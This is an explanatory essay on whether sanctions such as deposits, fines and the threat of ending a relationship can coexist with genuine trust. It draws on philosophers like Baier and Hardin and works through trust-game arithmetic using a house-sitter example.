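# Can sanctions for untrustworthy behaviour coexist with genuine trust?

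## Trust, reliance and sanctions: what the question asks

Trust is an attitude towards people on whom one depends. A patient trusts a surgeon to operate with care, and someone who confides in a friend trusts him to keep the secret. A sanction is a penalty that people impose on someone for untrustworthy behaviour, from a prison sentence to the end of a friendship. Both trust and sanctions help people cooperate when one of them has to act first and could lose by it. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether they can do so together, in the same relationship and over the same matter. Many philosophers hold that trusting someone means leaving oneself vulnerable to that person's choice, whereas sanctions are usually meant to ensure that the person chooses a certain way.

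Suppose a woman who is going abroad for a month gives her keys to a house-sitter. Before she leaves, he gives her a $500 deposit, and they agree that he will forfeit it if anything is missing when she returns. She is the trustor, the one who trusts (if she does), and he is the trustee. The deposit is a conditional penalty, meaning that they agree on it in advance and he loses it only if he breaks his word. He looks after the house well and gets his money back. We could say that she trusted him and took a sensible precaution, or that the deposit took the place of trust and she had only assurance, which is confidence that he would cooperate because his incentives required it, whatever his character.

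### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that you might trust your neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier proposed a variant in which A trusts B with some valued thing, C. On her version, the trustee normally has some discretion, within limits, in looking after C. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. A house-sitter has similar discretion. If a pipe bursts, he must decide whom to call and what to move first, and no list of instructions will cover every case. Baier thinks this discretion creates the special danger of trust, because a trustee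 can abuse it and pass the abuse off as an honest mistake.

If trust always takes the three-part form, A trusts B to do X, then a deposit against missing furniture bears only on the furniture, and the owner may go on trusting the sitter with the cat and the alarm code. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, thinks the two-part form, A trusts B, is more basic. It is an attitude to the person, a presumption of his goodwill, and it explains why A trusts B to do particular things. On this view the deposit is harder to confine to the furniture, because it may reveal how the owner regards the sitter in general. Most philosophers favour the three-part form, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The question is also sharpest in that form, where it becomes whether the owner can trust the sitter with the furniture while holding a deposit against the loss of that same furniture.

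Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that trust is a kind of reliance, and that there can be reliance without trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes its definition of reliance from the philosopher Richard Holton: to rely on something is to plan on the supposition that it will happen. This doesn't require certainty, so a walker can rely on the weather holding and still have doubts. People rely on chairs and alarm clocks, and sometimes on other people in much the same way. In Baier's example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust differs from this kind of reliance, Baier writes, because "the trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed."

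One of Baier's examples of mere reliance involves a sanction. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a shop, the customers may stop trusting one another but still go on buying, because they count on everybody's fear of the newly appointed security guards. People can feel that fear and still bear any amount of ill will, so counting on it is not trust. Similarly, if the owner counts only on the sitter's wish to get his $500 deposit back, she relies on him without trusting him. But Baier adds that trust often comes mixed with other kinds of reliance. The same customers may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also trust him to want them unharmed. So whether an owner who holds a deposit trusts the sitter depends on what else she is counting on, and philosophers disagree about what that would have to be. On Baier's account it is his goodwill towards her, and on Katherine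 Hawley's it is a commitment on his part.

Betrayal does give a rough test. If the silver is gone and the $500 happens to cover its price, the owner might pocket the money and regard the matter as closed, as she might after a refund on a faulty burglar alarm. In that case, she had probably only been relying on him. If she feels that he has wronged her, although she is no poorer, then she had been counting on him in some further way. This is a test for ordinary cases, not a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an exception called therapeutic trust, as when parents leave teenagers with the house or the car, believing that they may well abuse the privilege, in the hope of making them more responsible over time. If the teenagers dent the car, the parents will arguably be disappointed but not betrayed, yet it seems natural to say that they trusted their children with it.

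### Kinds of sanction

Losing the deposit is only one of the penalties a dishonest house-sitter might face. In *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, Posner and Rasmusen list six kinds of penalty for breaking social norms, which are rules that people follow although the state neither made nor enforces them. The first kind is automatic, as when someone drives on the wrong side of the road and crashes. The next three are guilt, shame, and the harm people do themselves by revealing something discreditable about their character. The last two are punishments that also burden whoever imposes them, whether one other person or many.

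That list is too broad for the dispute about trust because it includes guilt, which nobody has to impose. If guilt counted as a sanction, everyone with a conscience would be acting under one, and if sanctions excluded trust, nobody could trust a conscientious person. The sanctions in dispute are penalties that other people impose, or that the trustee lets them impose. These differ in several ways, and an objection that holds against one kind may fail against another.

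Some sanctions are formal. Courts and professional bodies impose them under written rules, and Faulkner's examples include fines, prison sentences and the loss of a professional's legal right to practise. Informal sanctions work through exclusion, as when people stop recommending the offender or stop speaking to him. They need not be meant as punishment. An owner who declines to have the sitter back may simply be avoiding another loss, and Posner and Rasmusen note that the enforcer gains from this kind of refusal. Baier finds an informal sanction in promising itself. She more or less accepts David Hume's account, on which anyone who makes a promise exposes himself to the penalty of never being trusted again if he breaks it. This makes it harder to claim that sanctions always drive out trust, because even a promise between friends would then be a case of assurance.

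It also matters who imposes the penalty. The owner can do it herself, by dismissing the sitter or telling him what she thinks of him, but that takes effort and she may not bother. (Posner and Rasmusen report that Corsicans dealt with this problem by ostracising anyone who failed to avenge an injury.) Third parties such as neighbours or a court can act in her place, though somebody first has to inform them. Or the trustee can accept the penalty in advance, as the house-sitter does. The sociologist Werner Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, calls this posting a hostage, and he takes an extreme example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go straight to the police. Both would gain if the prisoner could credibly promise silence. So the prisoner might confess to something that exposes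 him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of his captor. The trustee seeks the sanction himself in this case, which is a reason to hesitate before treating penalties only as something that suspicious trustors demand.

A penalty may deter the trustee, compensate the trustor, or do both. If the sitter's forfeited $500 goes to the owner, it does both. If they agree that it will go to a charity, it only deters him. Insurance on the furniture compensates her without changing his incentives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats insurance as compatible with trust, since a parent who buys extra cover before lending a teenager the car has not stopped trusting the teenager. If that is right, the trouble with sanctions comes from deterrence rather than compensation. A pledge can also have an effect that Raub (2004) calls signalling, when the trustor can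 learn something about the trustee that she cannot observe from his willingness to make the pledge.

The house-sitter loses his deposit if anything has gone missing, even if a burglar took it. To that extent the deposit is an agreement about who bears bad luck, and it is a sanction in the strict sense only when the house-sitter caused the loss.

Lastly, some sanctions are already in place, while people threaten or arrange others for a particular occasion. The law against theft applied to the sitter long before he met the owner. Neither of them need mention it, and she did nothing to place him under it. Baier gives the example of a plumber she lets into her basement. It does not occur to her to make him promise not to blow her up, and if he did plant explosives there, his wrong would not be a breach of contract. People ordinarily deal with one another under laws they give no thought to. When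 two people arrange a deposit, however, they discuss a particular failure by one of them and put a price on it.

### The trust game

Economists study these matters with an experiment called the trust game or investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). *Investment Game*, in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics, gives the usual rules. Two players who do not know each other's identity start with $10 each. The first may send any part of her $10 to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The second player then decides how much to give back, if anything, and the game ends.

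Suppose the first player sends all 10. The experimenter triples it to 30, so the second player now holds 40. If he returns 20, both finish with 20, twice what they began with. If he keeps everything, she finishes with 0 and he with 40. A second player who cares only about his own money will keep everything, and a first player who foresees this will send nothing. Both then stay at 10, although any return of more than 10 and less than 30 would have left both better off. In practice many people send money and many return some, but sending is still a risk because the second player gains by keeping everything. The amount sent is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a first player may send money out of generosity. Researchers need further control games to separate generosity from trust.

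Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out reputation, binding contracts and threats of punishment. Because the basic game contains no sanctions, an experimenter can add one and see what changes. Raub works out how large a penalty must be to deter abuse in a simplified version, where the trustee can only honour or abuse trust. The trustee receives R if he honours trust and a larger amount, T, if he abuses it. Before play he may pledge a bond worth K to him, which he loses only if he abuses trust. Abuse then brings him T − K, so honouring trust earns him more whenever K > T − R. With the figures above, T is 40 and R is 20, so any bond worth more than 20 is enough. The table shows the results for a bond of 25 that the second player loses if he returns nothing, on Raub's simplifying assumption that the first player does not receive the lost bond.

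| What happens | No penalty (first player, second player) | Bond of 25 (first player, second player) |
|---|---|---|
| First player sends nothing | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| First sends 10, second returns 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| First sends 10, second returns nothing | 0, 40 | 0, 15 |

The same calculation applies to the house. If the sitter cares only about money, a $500 deposit will deter the theft of a $300 camera but not of a $5,000 painting. In Raub's model, if the bond is large enough, a self-interested trustee pledges it, a self-interested trustor goes first, and the trustee honours her move. This solves the problem of cooperation, but we cannot determine from the payoffs whether a trustor who sends her money because of the bond has trusted anybody.

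### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle comes from three claims, each of which has a good deal to be said for it.

1. Trust needs openness to another person's free choice.
2. Sanctions close that openness.
3. Many relationships with sanctions are trusting relationships.

If the first two are true, nobody trusts where a sanction applies, and according to the third people do so all the time.

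Philosophers largely agree on the first claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we had a guarantee that others would come through for us, we would not need to trust them, and that the trustor must be content for the trustee to have some discretionary power. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepted vulnerability to ill will that is possible but not expected.

The case for the second claim starts from what people do when trust runs out. Faulkner, following the social theorist Jon Elster, describes trust as forgoing precautions. Someone who trusts her partner will leave her closed diary on the desk where he will see it, rather than lock it in a drawer. Similarly, two people who trust each other shake hands on a deal, and adding a legally enforceable contract is a precaution like locking the drawer. Faulkner also draws on the philosopher David Gauthier to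 class sanctions as an external solution to the problem of trust. They make cooperation rational by changing the trustee's situation, so they do not explain how relying on him could have been rational in the original situation.

The evidence for the third comes from ordinary life. Patients trust surgeons who can lose their licences, and employers trust cashiers whom they could dismiss and prosecute. Even Baier, who warns against taking contract as the model for all trust, does not deny that contractors can trust each other. She says contracts let people trust "with minimal vulnerability", and she calls trust in a fellow contractor a limit case, in which people take fewer risks for the sake of lesser goods.

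At least one of the three claims must be rejected or weakened. One could reject the third and say that patients and employers have only assurance, which they loosely call trust, but that would leave very little trust anywhere. One could reject or dilute the first, as Russell Hardin's account allows, since it bases trust on the trustee's own interest in keeping the relationship going. Or one could weaken the second, so that it holds of some sanctions and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for this when it suggests that monitoring and constraint perhaps reduce trust only after a certain threshold, though nobody has said where that threshold lies.

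Those who think that sanctions and trust exclude each other have four arguments. The argument from risk is that an effective sanction removes the vulnerability that a trustor has to accept. The argument from motive is that a trustee who does what he was trusted to do only to escape a penalty is not acting for the kind of reason a trustor relies on. The argument from evidence is that good conduct under threat of a penalty reveals nothing about character, so the trustor never gains grounds for trusting. The argument from message is that asking for a penalty tells the trustee that he is suspected, and nobody can trust and distrust the same person about the same matter. One of these arguments can apply where another does not. For example, a $5 deposit would leave the owner almost as exposed as before, so the argument from risk would hardly apply, but the sitter might still find the deposit insulting.

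## Risk and vulnerability under a penalty

The argument from risk is short:

1. Trusting someone requires accepting vulnerability to that person.
2. An effective penalty for breach removes that vulnerability.
3. So an effective penalty removes trust.

If the $500 deposit protects the owner's furniture, then according to this argument she doesn't trust the sitter with it, whatever she feels about him.

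The first premise owes much of its appeal to Elster's description of trust. In a passage Faulkner quotes, Elster writes that to trust is "to lower one's guard" and take no precautions, even though the other person might prove incompetent or opportunistic enough to make them seem justified. Someone can be exposed without lowering her guard in this way. Suppose the owner has to leave for a family emergency and the sitter is the only person she can find. She takes no precautions only because she has no time, and she may worry about the silver every night. Faulkner points out that circumstances can force us to rely on someone, whereas trust is willing.

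Carolyn McLeod suggests in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that monitoring and constraint perhaps reduce trust only past some threshold. If so, the conclusion above is too strong. The owner's trust might survive a $50 deposit, but little of it would remain if she required a deposit worth as much as the house and put a camera in every room. Following the economist Partha Dasgupta, McLeod says that trust matters before we can monitor what others do, and she adds that it also matters when we refuse to monitor them out of respect. Penalties and monitoring tend to go together, because the owner can't keep the deposit for a missing vase unless she checks whether the vase is there.

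### Trust as a bet

Putting numbers on the risk helps show how much vulnerability a penalty removes. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman (1982) compares trusting someone to placing a bet. In his main example, a Norwegian shipowner telephones Hambros, a merchant bank in London, on a Friday afternoon. An Amsterdam shipyard will not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager at Hambros arranges the payment within minutes, with no contract. The bank earns interest and future business if the shipowner repays the money, and loses £200,000 if he doesn't.

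Coleman thinks only three quantities matter to such a decision: the possible gain G, the possible loss L, and the probability p that the trustee will keep faith. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when p is greater than L / (G + L). In the trust game, a first player who sends her 10 gains 10 if the second player returns 20 and loses 10 if he keeps everything, so p must be greater than 10/20, or one half.

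Compensation reduces the loss. Suppose an insurer pays the first player 6 whenever the second player keeps everything. She now stands to lose 4, so p need only exceed 4/14, or about 0.29, and she can deal with people she thinks will probably cheat her.

| Compensation after a breach | Remaining loss | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.09 |
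| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only a full guarantee brings the loss to zero. With one, she should send the money to anyone who has the slightest chance of returning it. She can still gain but can't lose, because she will finish with 20 if he returns it and 10 if he doesn't.

On some definitions she would stop trusting long before that. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, in a 1962 definition cited by Kretschmer, counts an act as trust only if the loss from abuse would be greater than the gain from good faith. The basic trust game doesn't meet this condition, because the gain and the loss are equal, and any compensation makes the loss smaller than the gain. But the condition seems too strict. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer bales hay for a neighbour he doesn't know before the rain comes, and asks only for the cost of the fuel. He risks an afternoon's work for the prospect of similar help in a future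 emergency, which might be worth far more to him. It would be odd to deny that he trusted his neighbour just because he had more to gain than to lose.

A deterrent fine instead raises p, while leaving the gain and the loss at 10, so p must still exceed one half. Suppose the first player thinks that four in ten second players would return 20 out of decency, and that the other six care only about money. Then p is 0.4, so she keeps her 10. Now suppose a second player loses the bond of 25 if he returns nothing. He gains only 20 by keeping everything, so the selfish players return the money too, and p rises to 1.

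Schelling, writing about arms agreements, describes a kind of enforcement besides punishment and damages, in which a breach releases the other side from its obligations. This does not protect a first player who has already sent all her money. If she could send it one unit at a time and stop at the first breach, she would never have more than one unit at stake.

The philosopher J. Adam Carter draws a similar line between reducing the risk of betrayal and reducing the harm it would do. Insurance on a teenager's car reduces only the harm. Parents who drive behind the teenager all the way reduce the risk of betrayal, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers plausibly incompatible with trusting. But Coleman's arithmetic gives no reason to treat the two differently. With p at 0.4 and nothing to protect her, the first player's expected loss is 0.6 × 10, or 6. Compensation of 6 cuts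 it to 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, and so would a fine that raised p to 0.76. If deterrence threatens trust in a way that insurance doesn't, the reason must have to do with how deterrence works on the trustee, since both can reduce the expected loss equally.

### What penalties leave exposed

The second premise, that an effective penalty removes vulnerability, holds for few actual penalties. Many breaches go undetected. If the sitter reads the owner's letters and puts them back in order, she will never know that she had a reason to keep his deposit. Even a penalty that will probably be enforced may not deter. A selfish player who thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of losing a bond of 25 expects to lose 17.5 by keeping the money, which is less than the 20 he gains. The bond deters him only if he thinks the chance of losing it is above 80 per cent. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain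 Enforcement*, found a similar effect in a public goods game, where each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund. Penalties failed to make people cooperate when enforcement was unlikely.

Some people openly break an agreement and pay the penalty. *Efficient Breach of International Agreements* (1994) observes that parties often break contracts despite the threat of a lawsuit. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the legal duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. A sitter who took this view might leave after a week because someone had offered him $1,000 to look after another house. He would forfeit the $500 and still come out ahead. The owner would have the money, but nobody would be looking after the cat.

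Contracts also leave the trustee some discretion, and it is hard to attach a penalty to decisions that nobody foresaw. According to Russell Hardin, virtually all writers on trust agree that trusting involves "the risk that the other will abuse the power of discretion" (quoted in Gordon 2022, *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*). The sitter who has to deal with a burst pipe has that power even if he has paid a deposit.

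Some losses cannot be made good by any payment. In one of Coleman's examples, a lonely schoolgirl lets a boy she hardly knows walk her home through some woods, where he assaults her. She tells no one until later, when she confides in a man she has come to trust. The boy is subject to severe criminal penalties, but they do not stop him, nobody imposes them, and no compensation could restore what she has lost. Coleman adds that she did not know beforehand what she stood to lose. In such cases, nobody can calculate how large a penalty would have to be.

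Deterrence also gives people little protection against incompetence and bad luck. FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, which deals with villages that manage a common resource, notes that in theory a severe enough threat never has to be carried out, because nobody will defect. In practice, people make mistakes, and a drought or another hazard may drive them to break the rules, so FAO concludes that punishments must be flexible. But a trustee may hope to escape a flexible punishment, so a community that allows for honest mistakes also leaves its members somewhat exposed to dishonesty.

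All this suggests that the owner could confine her trust to whatever the deposit doesn't cover. She might rely on the deposit to protect the furniture, but trust the sitter with her letters, the cat, and the $5,000 painting, which the deposit is too small to deter him from taking. This is often a fair description of how people do business. But vulnerability is at most a necessary condition of trust, so her remaining exposure does not show that she trusts him. She may simply accept the uncovered risk so that she can spend a month abroad, just as she might buy a cheap burglar alarm and put up with its faults.

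### Two senses of vulnerability

A defender of the argument could accept all these limits and say that a penalty displaces trust to the extent that it works. This reply treats vulnerability as the probability of loss, but then a good character would displace trust as well. Suppose the sitter has looked after the house every summer for twenty years and the owner now puts p at 0.99. She would hardly be vulnerable to him, so she should hardly count as trusting him, which can't be right. According to McLeod's entry, the danger of trusting is eliminated when the trustee is in fact trustworthy, and such trust is well-grounded.

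Vulnerability could instead mean that the trustee is able to harm the trustor. Trust does require vulnerability in this sense, but a penalty doesn't remove it. Even a perfectly honest sitter is able to steal the silver, because he has the keys. If the owner holds his $500 deposit, he can still steal the silver and lose the deposit, whereas he couldn't steal it from a bank vault. The argument from risk is persuasive because it switches from one meaning of vulnerability to the other.

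A better version of this argument is that trust may require the trustor to depend on what the trustee is like, so that she would lose if he turned out to be selfish or hostile. A large enough penalty ends this dependence. If the second player is certain to forfeit a bond of 25 for keeping the money, he will return it whether he is selfish or decent, and the first player need not care which he is. This would also place McLeod's threshold at the point where even a selfish trustee would keep faith, which in the simple trust game is a bond of 20. With a smaller bond, a selfish player still keeps the money, so the first player depends on decency as much as she did without a bond.

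Outside the laboratory, the threshold will be blurred because the owner doesn't know what tempts the sitter, or how strongly. Still, this version of the argument from risk applies only to penalties that are both large and nearly certain, and most penalties in ordinary life are not.

### Having a penalty and relying on it

A trustor might take no account of even an overwhelming penalty. Gordon makes a similar point about monitoring. Suppose you trust a very reliable relative with a task, and halfway through you can't avoid seeing him do it. If you watch him because you have become suspicious, your trust has begun to erode, but it seems unaffected if you have no suspicions and merely happen to see him. Gordon concludes that monitoring doesn't always erode trust, and that any tension between the two must concern monitoring that expresses an intention to reduce risk.

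The same goes for penalties such as the law against theft, which the owner may never think of while the sitter has her keys. Using Coleman's rule, we can test whether she relies on such a penalty by asking whether she would have gone ahead without it. Suppose a first player thinks that seven in ten second players are decent. Since 0.7 is more than one half, she would send her money with or without a bond. Another first player thinks only four in ten are decent, and sends her money because there is a bond. With the bond in place, both send their money and expect to get it back, but only the second needs the penalty, because the first would have trusted him anyway.

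Even if she would have trusted the sitter without a bond, she may hold one she didn't want, because an agency collects a deposit from every sitter or because he offered it. If she demanded it herself, it is harder to argue that she had lowered her guard in Elster's sense. Separately, the demand may offend him. The test of whether she would have trusted him anyway is also less reliable than the arithmetic makes it seem, because people who have always lived under a law against theft can't easily tell what they would do without it.

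Gordon goes further and argues that trust can survive even deliberate precautions. She imagines a couple, Alice and Sam, after Alice discovers that Sam has had an affair. Therapists often recommend that the unfaithful partner give free access to his phone, keep his receipts and answer questions about where he has been, and that the couple relax these arrangements over time. Alice checks on Sam to reduce her risk. Gordon admits that Alice's trust may have gone entirely and return only as she stops checking, but she thinks it at least as plausible that Alice still trusts Sam to some degree, and that this is partly why she monitors him instead of leaving. Alice differs from parents who secretly watch a babysitter on camera because she also aims to restore trust. The example supports the view that trust and precaution can coexist, but only for those who already think that trust comes in degrees.

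### Trusting the enforcer

Somebody has to impose the penalty, and Thomas Hobbes thought agreements depended on this. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that performing first is unreasonable unless a sovereign punishes breaches, because otherwise the first party has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. Hobbes's subjects can then rely on one another, but each of them is exposed to the sovereign, whom nobody can punish. John Locke later complained that this was like protecting oneself from polecats and foxes by submitting to lions.

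For Dasgupta (2012), the basic question for any group with a joint plan is when its members can regard one another's promises as credible. A threat of punishment helps only if people believe it. In *Trust as a Commodity* (1988), he concluded that people must therefore also trust the agency that does the punishing. If the owner thinks that the local court is corrupt or takes ten years to hear a case, a contract adds little to the sitter's word.

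Compensation depends on other people in the same way. In Coleman's shipping example, the money came from a bank in Amsterdam, which paid the shipyard because Hambros asked it to. The Amsterdam bank would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros, which would have to repay the £200,000 if he defaulted. Coleman calls Hambros a guarantor. It could take on this role only because it knew a good deal about the shipowner and the Amsterdam bank had great confidence in it. Hambros now bore the risk that the shipowner would not pay, which left the Amsterdam bank with the much smaller risk that Hambros would not pay.

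This sort of confidence can decline. In surveys reported by Coleman, the share of American adults with a great deal of confidence in the people running major institutions fell between 1966 and 1976 for seven of nine institutions, including Congress and the executive branch. Enforcers can also abuse their position. Susan Shapiro's *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* examines the rules, inspectors and insurance-like arrangements that societies use to try to keep agents honest when no personal relationship does so. She argues that these guardians of trust create more opportunities for abuse and encourage trustees to perform less well.

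Wang and Ng (2015), in *Can Centralized Sanctioning Promote Trust in Social Dilemmas?*, added a third player to the trust game, an authority that chooses whether to punish the trustee after a breach. Punishing reduces the authority's own payoff. It deters abuse but doesn't compensate the trustor. Trustees and authorities come in two types. A good trustee prefers to honour trust, while a bad one prefers to abuse it if he can do so unpunished. A good authority always punishes a breach. A bad one would like to avoid the loss from punishing, but it receives a reward larger than that loss in every round in which trust is placed and honoured. The trustor can only estimate which types she faces. The game lasts two rounds.

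In the last round a bad authority never punishes, because it has no future reward to protect. So a bad trustee honours trust only if the probability that the authority is good exceeds (T − R) / ψ, where ψ is the size of the punishment and T − R is what he gains by a breach. With the figures above and a punishment of 25, this threshold is 20/25, or 0.8. The trustor places trust if she thinks the probability that the authority is good exceeds this threshold. Otherwise she places trust only if the probability that the trustee is good exceeds one half, the threshold from Coleman's rule.

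The threshold is lower in the first round, at 0.8 squared, or 0.64, because a bad authority may punish a breach to pass for a good one. If it let the breach pass, nobody would risk anything in the second round. A trustor who thinks the authority is good with probability 0.7 can expect even a bad trustee to honour her trust in the first round and cheat her in the second. She is certain to take the risk in the second round only if she also thinks the trustee is probably good.

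If she puts the authority above 0.8, she sends her money in both rounds and the trustee returns it, however low her opinion of him. Wang and Ng count this as the highest level of trust in their model. They hypothesise, without reporting an experiment, that an authority could reduce the decline in trustworthiness often seen in the last rounds of trust games. But "placing trust" in their model means only taking the risk. If a trustor is nearly sure that the trustee is bad and sends her money because she is confident of the authority, she doesn't trust the trustee in any sense that Baier would recognise. If she trusts anyone, it is the authority. She is counting on it to punish at its own expense in the last round, when it has no incentive to do so and nobody will penalise it if it doesn't.

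## Encapsulated interest: trust based on the wish to keep a relationship

A trustor who relies on an authority to punish breaches needs to know very little about the trustee. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, thought that trust more often depends on the trustee's wish to go on dealing with the trustor. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his definition from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002): I trust you because "you value the continuation of our relationship" and therefore have interests of your own in taking mine into account. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest because your interests contain mine. If the sitter takes care of the silver because he hopes the owner will ask him back next summer, she can trust him in Hardin's sense. But he would also lose next summer's job if he stole the silver, so this kind of trust has a built-in penalty for breach.

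### What the trustee has to encapsulate

Hardin's account requires more than a match between two people's interests. Suppose the sitter locks every door at night because he is afraid of burglars. This protects the owner's silver, but he would still lock them all if she wrote to say that a neighbour needed to get in at night. A sitter who wants her to ask him back would leave the side door unlocked for the neighbour, even if he slept less well. He has encapsulated her interests, because what he does changes when they change.

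The same distinction explains Hardin's view of Kant, whose neighbours told the time by his morning walk. In a passage that Faulkner quotes, Hardin says that trusting Kant to take the walk would require Kant's "having their interests at heart" when he decided to go. But their interests played no part in his decision, and he would have gone out at the same hour even if nobody had relied on him. So although the neighbours were right to rely on him, he was not trustworthy towards them.

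On Hardin's account, only a small change would be needed to make Kant trustworthy. Suppose a watchmaker across the street gives Kant dinner every Sunday and sets his clocks by Kant's walk. Kant wants the dinners to continue, so he goes out at eight even when he has a cold. He is now trustworthy towards the watchmaker in this matter, though no kinder than before. He is still not trustworthy towards the other neighbours, who also set their clocks by his walk.

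The continuing relationship gives the trustee a reason to care about whatever the trustor cares about, including things that neither of them has thought of yet. If the sitter hopes to come back next summer, he has a reason to deal sensibly with a burst pipe, because the owner will consider how he handled it when she decides whom to ask. A tip for looking after the silver would not give him that reason. The relationship also gives the owner a way of judging him, since she may know nothing about his moral character and still have a fair idea of how much he likes the house and how easily he could find another.

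His interest in the relationship may still be too weak to stop him from taking the $5,000 painting, even if he wants to come back next summer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLeod therefore groups Hardin with writers who see the central problem of trustworthiness as how likely the trustee's motivation is to exist and last. McLeod thinks Hardin's account may be valuable for relationships between people who can predict little about each other's motives beyond where their self-interest lies. Many business relationships are of this kind.

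### Losing the relationship as a penalty

David Hume described this kind of incentive in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours have corn that will ripen on successive days, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. Neither feels any kindness for the other. The one whose corn ripens second expects no gratitude if he helps first, so he doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. Hume thought that people avoid this outcome by learning that helping now brings more help later. Each neighbour can then help without caring about the other, because he foresees that the other will return the favour in the hope of receiving more help.

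Promises make the arrangement explicit, since anyone who says "I promise" accepts what Hume calls "the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure". Hume thought friendship could survive alongside this self-interested exchange. People still do favours for those they love without expecting any advantage, and they use the words "I promise" to distinguish the dealings in which they do expect something back.

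Like the sitter's deposit, Hume's penalty applies only after a breach. But nobody has to announce it or hold any money, and the trustor can impose it just by staying away. Her threat to do so is easy to believe because, in the trust game, a first player who has met a cheat gets 10 by keeping her money and 0 by sending it to him again. The penalty is only as large as the value the trustee puts on dealing with her, so a sitter with ten other houses to choose from loses very little when one owner drops him.

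Someone who keeps a friend's secrets partly because he enjoys her company need not think of losing her friendship as a penalty, and he would be surprised to hear that he was acting under a threat. Yet wanting to keep the friendship and wanting not to lose it are the same incentive. If every kind of sanction excluded trust, Hardin's account would have to be wrong. If his account is right about even some trusting relationships, then the second of the puzzle's three claims, that sanctions remove the openness trust needs, is too general.

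### The repeated trust game

The trust game shows how much the trustee must care about the future. Suppose that the same two players meet every summer, and each starts every round with 10. The first player sends all 10 of hers as long as the second, the trustee, has always returned 20. If he ever keeps everything, she never sends him anything again. He can either return 20 each time and earn 20 in every round, or keep everything once and earn 40 in that round but only 10 in every round afterwards.

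The answer depends on his discount factor, δ, the weight he gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it can reflect impatience or doubt that there will be a next round. If he keeps faith, his stream of payoffs is worth

20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20 / (1 − δ).

If he breaks faith now, it is worth

40 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 40 + 10δ / (1 − δ).

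Keeping faith is at least as good for him as a breach when 20 ≥ 40(1 − δ) + 10δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 20/30, or about 0.67. The numerator is his gain from a breach in the present round, 40 − 20. The denominator is what he gets from a breach minus what he gets in each later round, 40 − 10.

For example, suppose a trustee is perfectly patient but thinks each round has a two-in-three chance of being followed by another. He can then expect three rounds, including this one. Returning the money earns him 20 in each round, or 60 in total. A breach earns him 40 now and 10 in each of the two later rounds, which is also 60. If he expects more than three rounds, he does better by returning the money.

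In Hardin's terms, a trustee with a discount factor above 0.67 has encapsulated the first player's interest in getting her money back. She can trust him if she has grounds for believing that his discount factor is that high. A trustee with a discount factor of 0.5 also wants the relationship to continue, but not enough to return her money.

The arithmetic shows that keeping faith can be in the trustee's interest, but not that anyone will start cooperating. If the first player never sends any money and the second would always keep it, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, however patient they are. Lahno (2004), in *Three Aspects of Interpersonal Trust*, argues that when there is more than one stable outcome, as here, people have to coordinate, and that an adequate account of trust must therefore include its affective side as well as beliefs about what others will do. A sitter who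 expects the owner to drop him whatever he does has no future relationship with her to protect, so his interest in the relationship depends partly on whether she already seems disposed to trust him.

### Adding a fine to the relationship

Now suppose an outside authority fines the second player F whenever he keeps everything, and the first player still stops dealing with him. A breach then brings him 40 − F, and the condition for keeping faith becomes δ ≥ (20 − F) / (30 − F).

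| Fine for a breach | Discount factor needed to keep faith |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20/30, or 0.67 |
| 4 | 16/26, or 0.62 |
| 10 | 10/20, or 0.50 |
| 16 | 4/14, or 0.29 |
| 20 | 0 |

A fine of 4 does little on its own, since a trustee who cared only about the present round would pay it and finish with 36 instead of 20. But trustees with discount factors between 0.62 and 0.67 would cheat if they faced only the fine or only the loss of the relationship, and would not if they faced both. For them the fine supports encapsulation, because they still have to care about dealing with the first player again, though slightly less than they would without the fine.

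With a fine of 20, by contrast, every trustee returns the money, even one who never expects to see the first player again. The fine also removes the bad outcome in which nobody starts, because the trustee now does as well by returning the money as by keeping it, whatever he thinks the first player will do later. She no longer needs to know anything about his attitude to the relationship. This suggests that the fine has replaced trust.

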